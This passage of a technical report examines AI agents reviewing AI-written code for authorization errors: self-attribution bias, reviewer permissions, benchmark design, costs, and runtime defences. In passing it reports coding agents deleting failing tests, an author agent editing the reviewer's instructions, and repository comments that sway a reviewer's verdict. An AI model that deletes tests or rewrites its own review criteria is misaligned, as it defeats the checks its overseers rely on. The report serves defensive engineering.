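A team can keep every authorization error that either reviewer reports and use two accounts to test the doubtful ones. The maintainer then has more reports to read, up to 154 per application if each reviewer makes 77, which is ABSENTIA's average.

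### Reviewing in the author's own conversation

The simplest way to get a review is to ask the author agent, in the same conversation, whether the code it just wrote is correct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the answer. Models wrote patches for real software projects and rated how correct each patch was, and the researchers ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked. The models gave some ratings in a new conversation, where the patch appeared to come from the user, and others in the conversation where the model had written the patch, either in the same response or in a later one.

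The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-5 rating its own patches, it was:

| Where GPT-5 rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In a later response in the same conversation | 0.92 |
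| In the same response | 0.89 |

Most of the damage came from higher ratings for patches that failed. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in all three formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A team that tests its reviewer only on code the reviewer did not write could miss this weakness.

Telling a model that it had written the code changed little. In a separate test on insecure patches, the average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. Letting the model reason more brought no consistent improvement either. The bias seems to come from the conversation itself, which a new session removes. Khullar and colleagues saw the bias in all ten models they studied, though not in every combination of model and task. Their patches had ordinary faults rather than authorization errors.

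In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) found weaker evidence on the same 30 texts with planted errors. Reviews in a new session had an average F1 of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the author's session. A second review in the author's session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new session. An earlier version of the paper reported a clearer advantage for new sessions, which disappeared after Song excluded a run whose records couldn't be verified. Using a new session takes so little effort that even modest evidence is enough reason to do it.

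It is less obvious what the reviewer should receive in that session. Reviewers that also saw the original request scored 23.8%, lower than those that saw only the text, although the difference isn't quite significant. A reviewer checking authorization still needs the request, because it may contain the only written policy. The reviewer can do without the author's plan and explanations, in which the author argues that the code does what the user asked.

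A second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's report until it has finished its own. This applies to human reviewers too. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the AI's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

### When neither agent has the rule

Using a new session or a different model for the review does not help if the policy is missing. Suppose nobody has written down that only managers may delete invoices, and the author agent lets every employee of the right company delete them. A reviewer on any model may find that the handler compares accounts correctly and approve it. Five approvals would be no more informative than one, because all five would rest on the same guess that any employee of the company may delete its invoices. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites earlier work that identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important source of shared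 faults. Knowledge defects of this kind also caused most of the vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

The author agent's tests can't be relied on to catch a shared error, since they may be based on the same guess. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* adds that agents sometimes delete failing tests and recommends that people write the authorization tests.

Several reviewers can still help reveal a missing rule if each must write down the policy it infers before judging the code. If one writes that any employee may delete invoices and another writes that only managers may, someone responsible for the product needs to decide which rule should apply. Agreement is much less informative, since both reviewers may have assumed the rule that applications usually follow.

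### Text in the repository

A reviewer agent reads comments, commit messages, documentation and change descriptions along with the code. Whoever writes this text can influence the reviewer's verdict, deliberately or by accident. One study summarised in *Trusting the Tool* gave eight models statements about who had written a function or what an earlier analysis had concluded. The statements influenced all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code. They had less effect on the models' ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

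*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) suggests that a reviewer might report fewer flaws when the author is described as a long-time contributor, and detect more when the author is described as a newcomer. Telling a reviewer to distrust every author could therefore raise its recall, but would probably also produce more false alarms.

*Trusting the Tool* also cites a study of only 100 samples that found no significant effect of misleading comments on leading models. In another study, separating the code from unverifiable comments protected the reviewer better than telling it to distrust the comments. This suggests controlling what the reviewer reads instead of relying on a warning in its prompt.

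However, deleting every comment would lose useful information. A comment may name the file that contains the real access check, which prevents a false alarm. A leftover note about a missing security check may reveal an error. A reviewer can treat comments as unverified claims, using them to decide where to look but not as grounds to clear the code. If the code's author comments that the gateway compares accounts, the reviewer has to find and cite the line that does so. Yang and colleagues built a similar rule into FLINT.

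A team could apply this by first giving the reviewer the code without comments. In a second pass with the comments, the reviewer could add findings or point to code that resolves an earlier one, but would not be allowed to dismiss a finding based on a comment alone. None of these studies has tested this arrangement on authorization errors.

The reviewer's instructions need protection too. Coding agents often read standing instructions from files in the repository. OWASP recommends treating changes to such files as security-critical and requiring a developer's approval before an agent changes its own instructions. If the author agent can edit the review checklist or the access matrix, it can change the standard its code is reviewed against, even unintentionally. The harness should load both from a location the author agent can't write to.

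### What the reviewer may read and do

Text can mislead a reviewer agent, so the agent's permissions should limit the harm it can do if misled. Reading code for authorization errors requires very little access. ABSENTIA's agents can read parts of files, list and search the source files, and look up imports, all within the repository directory. They can't change files or run the application. OWASP recommends giving review agents in a build system only the permissions they need, no deployment keys, and an isolated environment without production secrets.

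Read-only access doesn't protect secrets stored in the files. A developer's working copy of the billing service may include the database password in a file that Git ignores. OWASP warns that AI tools read the file system directly, so Git's ignore list doesn't hide the file from them. A fresh copy of the repository leaves out ignored files but still contains any passwords committed by mistake, so the team should search for those first.

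The reviewer can report findings without write access to the repository by passing them to a small, ordinary program that posts them as comments and holds the only token for doing so. OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted input to the next, which matters if the author agent will use the report to repair the code. A report with fixed fields for the file, line, request and effect leaves less room for stray instructions than free text does.

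Confirming a finding requires more access than reviewing code, so a separate tester should do it, using accounts that exist only on the test copy. If the reviewer also confirmed findings on the live service, an agent that reads untrusted text would have working credentials for real customers' invoices.

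## Measuring a reviewer and deciding what it may approve

A team should test a reviewer agent on the team's own code before letting the agent influence which changes are merged. Published results are only a rough guide, because frameworks, policies and coding habits differ between applications. The team can build a test from errors it already knows about and rerun the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

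### Building a test from the team's own code

Past authorization errors make the best test cases. For each one, the tester saves the code from just before and just after the fix and writes an answer key. The keys in BAC-BENCH, the benchmark Duarte and colleagues built for ABSENTIA, are a good model. Each key records the rule the route should have enforced, how the code breaks it, the affected routes, the files involved and the lines the fix changed. A security researcher compared every case with the code and corrected the key wherever the public record was wrong.

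Most teams have only a few recorded errors. The tester can add cases by weakening correct checks, as Yang and colleagues did with working fixes, and then confirm with two accounts that the attack succeeds. For example, the tester could remove the account condition from the corrected invoice query. Planted errors may be easier to catch than those an author agent makes itself, so the two kinds need separate scores.

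The test also needs safe code to measure false alarms. The fixed versions provide some, and the tester should add handlers that look suspicious but are safe, such as one whose check is in middleware or one that returns public data. On a set of Java test cases for injection errors, ABSENTIA flagged every vulnerable case but also 62% of the safe ones.

Each case needs several runs because results vary. In three runs on eight small applications, ABSENTIA found five of the eight known errors every time. After two more runs, only four had been found every time. A team that will run the reviewer once per change should use the average result of a single run, not the best of five.

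The tester can score the reports against the key as Duarte and colleagues did, crediting only reports that identify the broken rule. A report that `get_invoice` lacks rate limiting is about the right handler, but following it would not fix the missing ownership check.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the reviewer finds 18 of 20 errors, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 70% to 97%.

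### Shortcuts that inflate the score

Public errors are convenient test cases, but the advisory and the fix may be in the model's training data. To limit this risk, Duarte and colleagues accepted only advisories published in 2025 or later, though models trained later may have been trained on those too. Errors from a private repository are safer. The tester should also remove later commits from the test copy so that the reviewer can't look up the fix in the project's history.

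Using a model as the judge saves time, but how much it distorts the score depends on what it is judging. Comparing a report with an answer key is fairly easy, and the model that did this for BAC-BENCH nearly always agreed with a person. Deciding whether a new report is real without a key is harder. A model confirmed 50% of ABSENTIA's reports, while a person confirmed 42%. In an average audit of 77 reports, the model would therefore count about six more as real. The person was one of the paper's authors but did not see the model's verdicts while judging. A team could let a model match reports to answer keys and have people judge at least a sample of the reports that match no key.

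Scoring only the vulnerable versions can change which reviewer looks best. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, that method would have put Codex ahead of Claude Code, although Claude Code did better on pairs.

Vendors' figures often leave out recall. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore a bad finding without marking it, and the figure doesn't count problems the reviewer missed. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates fell by more than half during testing, but doesn't give the rate before or after.

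### What a report leaves behind

Suppose an application has 220 routes, the median in BAC-BENCH, and ten authorization errors. A reviewer with 63% recall and 50% precision, close to ABSENTIA's results, would find about six of the errors, miss about four and make about six false reports. The table compares this with a review of a single change that contains one error, assuming the same recall and independent misses.

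| | Application with ten errors | Change with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, on average | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| Errors left, on average | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| Chance that no error remains | 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1% | 63% |
| Chance that the reviewer finds no error | 0.37¹⁰ ≈ 0.005% | 37% |

The 1% is approximate because ABSENTIA's 19 out of 30 is compatible with a true recall between about 46% and 78%, which gives a 0.04% to 8% chance that no error remains. That chance could be higher if the ten errors have a common cause. For example, if the author agent left out the same check in ten handlers, a reviewer that recognises the omission once may recognise it every time.

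If the whole application contained ten errors, the reviewer would miss all of them in about one of every 20,000 reviews. So if the report is empty, the team can conclude that the application probably has far fewer errors, or that something went wrong, such as an empty list of routes. The team can't rule out errors entirely, because the reviewer would miss a single error 37% of the time.

On a change, an empty report is an ordinary event whether or not there is an error, and its meaning depends mostly on how common errors are. Suppose that a team merges 200 changes a month and ten of them contain one authorization error each. The reviewer misses 3.7 of the errors on average, and those changes look the same as the 190 sound ones. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a change with an empty report contains an error is

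3.7 / (190 + 3.7) ≈ 1.9%.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because the chance was only 5% before anybody reviewed the change. By the end of the month, about four errors have reached the main version, and there is again about a 1% chance that none has.

When errors are rarer, an empty report is even more likely to be correct, so it shows even less about the reviewer. In 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, about one per hundred commits. If those were all the serious errors, a program that always returned an empty report would have been right for about 99% of commits. The counts cover all types of vulnerability and include only what the product found, so they don't show how common authorization errors are.

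### Human reviewers miss errors too

A team should compare a reviewer agent with its existing review process, which is imperfect. There is little evidence on how well people find authorization errors. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites one study that described manual review as potentially impractical because finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers. It also cites evidence that security instructions help developers notice vulnerabilities. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught vulnerabilities with reviews that missed them. Because it selected reviews by outcome, it can help explain why reviewers miss vulnerabilities but can't establish how often they do.

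Many changes get only a quick look. Before Anthropic introduced its own review agents, 16% of pull requests (proposed changes) at the company received substantive comments, compared with 54% afterwards. Some changes need no comment, so the 16% doesn't measure how many errors reviewers missed. Anthropic also reports that the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone.

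None of this shows whether people or agents find more authorization errors. A team can estimate this itself by giving some of the test cases to developers who haven't seen them, with the same access matrix and about as much time as they normally spend on a review. The most useful result is the share of errors missed by the agent that people catch. If people miss the same ones, adding human approval protects less than the team may expect.

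### Weighing the costs

Running the review is usually the smallest cost. An ABSENTIA audit of 220 routes would cost about $44. Anthropic's documentation for its change reviewer, *Code Review*, gives an average of $15 to $25 and 20 minutes per review. At 200 changes a month, that is $3,000 to $5,000, or several times as much if a new review starts whenever the author adds commits.

At 15 minutes each, the 77 reports from an average ABSENTIA audit would take a person 19 hours to read. ABSENTIA gives most of its reports the highest confidence, so the maintainer can't use confidence to decide which to read first. A careless reviewer can easily shift this work to others. Stöckli told Help Net Security that GitHub's researchers try to do it themselves. They validate every report before sending it, leave out most low-severity findings, and usually send reports from their own accounts so that the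 maintainer has a person to ask.

A missed error can do far more harm than either. In November 2025, an access control flaw in OpenReview, a platform for reviewing scientific papers, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference. According to Duarte and colleagues, people who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored the earlier scores and put a different person in charge of each submission, but they couldn't make the reviewers anonymous again.

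A simple comparison helps to decide when a person should read a change after the agent has found nothing. Let p be the chance that the change contains an authorization error, r the agent's recall, h the share of the agent's missed errors that a person would catch, L the loss from an error that reaches customers, and C the cost of the person's time. Human review is worth its cost if

p × (1 − r) × h × L > C.

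Suppose that a missed error costs $50,000, a person would catch half of what the agent misses, and the review costs $50. For a new route with a 5% chance of an error, the expected saving from review is 0.05 × 0.37 × 0.5 × $50,000, or about $460, well above the cost of the review. For a spelling correction with a 0.01% chance, it is about $0.93. The saving equals the cost when the chance of an error is about 0.5%. A team will have to guess some of these numbers, but the chance of an error differs so much between kinds of change that even rough guesses should show which ones are worth reviewing.

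### What products may approve today

GitLab designed its security review agent never to approve a change, even when it finds no problems. The agent requests changes for critical or high-severity findings and posts less serious ones as comments.

Anthropic and OpenAI also emphasise human approval, but mostly for the patches their products write. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), which announced an early version of Claude Security, says that "Nothing is applied without human approval." OpenAI's *Codex Security*, a help page, says the product proposes patches for human review and never changes code automatically. These promises don't ensure that a person reads the author agent's original code after a scan finds nothing. That depends on the team's own rules for merging. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a training course, teaches teams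 to keep requiring a code owner (a person responsible for those files) to approve each change.

Anthropic's change reviewer does not approve or block changes. It marks its check as neutral, even when the review fails or times out. A team that wants to block merges can have its build system read the number of serious findings, but the system must also confirm that the review finished. Otherwise, an unreviewed change can pass as if it had no findings.

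Since September 2026, GitHub's Copilot reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and an approval lapses when somebody adds new commits. A review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub's documentation, which leaves little time to follow calls through a large application.

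Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an author agent edit the reviewer's instructions in the same change it submits for review.

Limits based on file paths are less effective for authorization than they seem. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that can require two reviews from the security team for every change to authentication files. But the flawed invoice handler would probably be in an ordinary invoice routes file, which such a rule wouldn't cover.

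### Rules for three decisions

Blocking a merge, asking for human review and approving without a human need different evidence. For the billing service, the rules might be:

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Block the merge | A test with two accounts confirms a finding, or the review didn't finish. A named person can override the block and must give a reason |
| Ask for human review | The reviewer makes an unconfirmed finding or meets a case that the access matrix doesn't cover. Also any change to a route, a query on customer data, a permission function, a row policy, a cloud role, a build token, the access matrix or the reviewer's instructions |
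| Approve without a human | An ordinary program establishes that the change can't affect any of these, for example because it only edits help text, and the review finishes without findings |

If the billing company blocked merges on unconfirmed findings at 50% precision, half of those findings would be false, and developers would soon get used to overriding the blocks. Requiring a test to confirm a finding before it blocks a merge solves most of this problem. An unconfirmed finding still goes to a person, because the test may have failed for a reason other than the finding being false.

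Approval depends on recall, which is much harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer's recall is at least 95%, a tester must test it on 59 representative errors and find no misses, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Few teams have recorded that many authorization errors. Even then, the result would apply only to errors like those in the test, and the reviewer would still have to avoid flagging sound code. For changes that affect authorization, an empty report therefore shouldn't replace a person's approval. The person should receive the relevant rows of the matrix and decide whether the code follows them before reading the agent's report.

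It makes sense to run the AI reviewer for a few weeks without letting it block or approve anything. OpenAI recommends starting with a few repositories and a dedicated group of reviewers. During this trial, the team can count false reports and compare the AI reviewer's results with what people find. Every authorization error that turns up later, in a penetration test or a customer complaint, becomes a new test case.

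### Protections that work when the review fails

Since reviewers of every kind miss errors, the application should limit the damage from a missing check. The simplest protection is denial by default, which means that the program refuses every request unless a rule allows it. In the billing service, this function could run before every handler:

```python
@app.before_request
def refuse_by_default():
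    view = app.view_functions.get(request.endpoint)
    rule = getattr(view, "access_rule", None)
    if rule is None or not rule(current_user):
        abort(403)
```

If the author agent adds the credit-note route without a rule, nobody can use it, and the first person who tries will notice. But the invoice route's rule would admit every employee, so the bakery employee could still open the law firm's invoice.

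A central authorization layer handles that case. Every handler calls one function, such as `invoices_for(current_user)`, which returns only the invoices that user may read. A static analyser can then enforce that no handler queries `Invoice` directly. The layer also concentrates authorization decisions in a few files, which makes GitHub's path-based rules much more useful. But an error in the central function affects every handler that calls it, so changes to it deserve the most careful review.

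Row policies enforce a similar restriction inside the database, so it applies even when a handler bypasses the central function. This works as long as the service passes the caller's identity to the database for each request and doesn't connect as a user exempt from the policies.

Runtime enforcement adds a separate program that checks requests while the application is running. Ndebugre (2026), in *BACGUARD*, presents a proxy that sits in front of an existing web application and needs no changes to its code. It handles a request in these steps:

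1. It converts the request to a standard form and rejects ambiguous ones, such as those that give the same parameter twice.
2. It establishes who the caller is from the login token or the stored session.
3. It works out who may use the route from the API documentation or from earlier traffic.
4. It looks up the object's owner in the application's database, following the links between tables.
5. It refuses the request if these facts show that the caller lacks permission. If they don't settle the question, it can pass the request to a language model.
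6. A language model checks certain responses for other users' data.

For the bakery employee's request, it would look up invoice 1042, find that the invoice belongs to the law firm's account, and refuse. Nothing she writes in the request can change this, because it reads the owner from the database.

Ndebugre tested BACGUARD on six applications, three of them deliberately vulnerable and three of them real products with known flaws. The most detailed comparison used VAmPI, one of the deliberately vulnerable ones:

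| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Web application firewall, which matches requests against known attack patterns | 40% | 25% |
| One language model that judges every request | 83% | 7.9% |
| BACGUARD | 100% | 0% |

BACGUARD's 100% block rate comes from only a few different attacks. The 150 attempts on VAmPI were five attacks, each repeated 30 times. BACGUARD also blocked every attack on the other five applications, but all six together had only 14 different attacks. Even if those were a random sample, blocking 14 out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate of about 81%. In a further test on an application Ndebugre hadn't used during development, BACGUARD blocked five requests for other people's vehicle locations and allowed the owner's request, all at a single endpoint.

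The evidence on false refusals is broader. BACGUARD refused none of 1,732 legitimate requests to three applications, but a script generated those requests, and real users may behave less predictably. An ordinary policy engine given the same facts made the same decisions about requests, so the benefit comes mainly from looking up the facts. The language model was needed only for a case where the response contained other users' data.

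BACGUARD also depends on how well the database records who may do what. In a small artificial test with shared objects, a rule that admitted only the owner refused three of five legitimate requests. BACGUARD avoids this by reading the tables that record sharing, and it leaves unclear cases to the application or to further review. Leaving a case to the application provides no protection if the application's own check is missing. By default, the version without a language model also lets through requests to routes it doesn't recognise.

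Speed is also a concern. Most decisions took about a millisecond, but under heavy load, with a tenth of requests going to a language model, the slowest responses took about two seconds and the application handled 42 requests per second instead of 232.

The source of the policy also matters when an author agent wrote the code. The database links each invoice to an account, but it doesn't record that only managers may delete invoices. BACGUARD could learn this rule from the API documentation, but if the author agent wrote the documentation and left the rule out, BACGUARD could miss it and every employee could still delete invoices.

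A proxy protects only the requests that pass through it. Sweet Security's researchers got past gateways by finding other routes to the services behind them, and attackers could do the same here. A tester checking a reviewer's finding should therefore attack a copy of the application that has no proxy. Otherwise the proxy may block the attack, and the team may dismiss a real error in the code as a false alarm.
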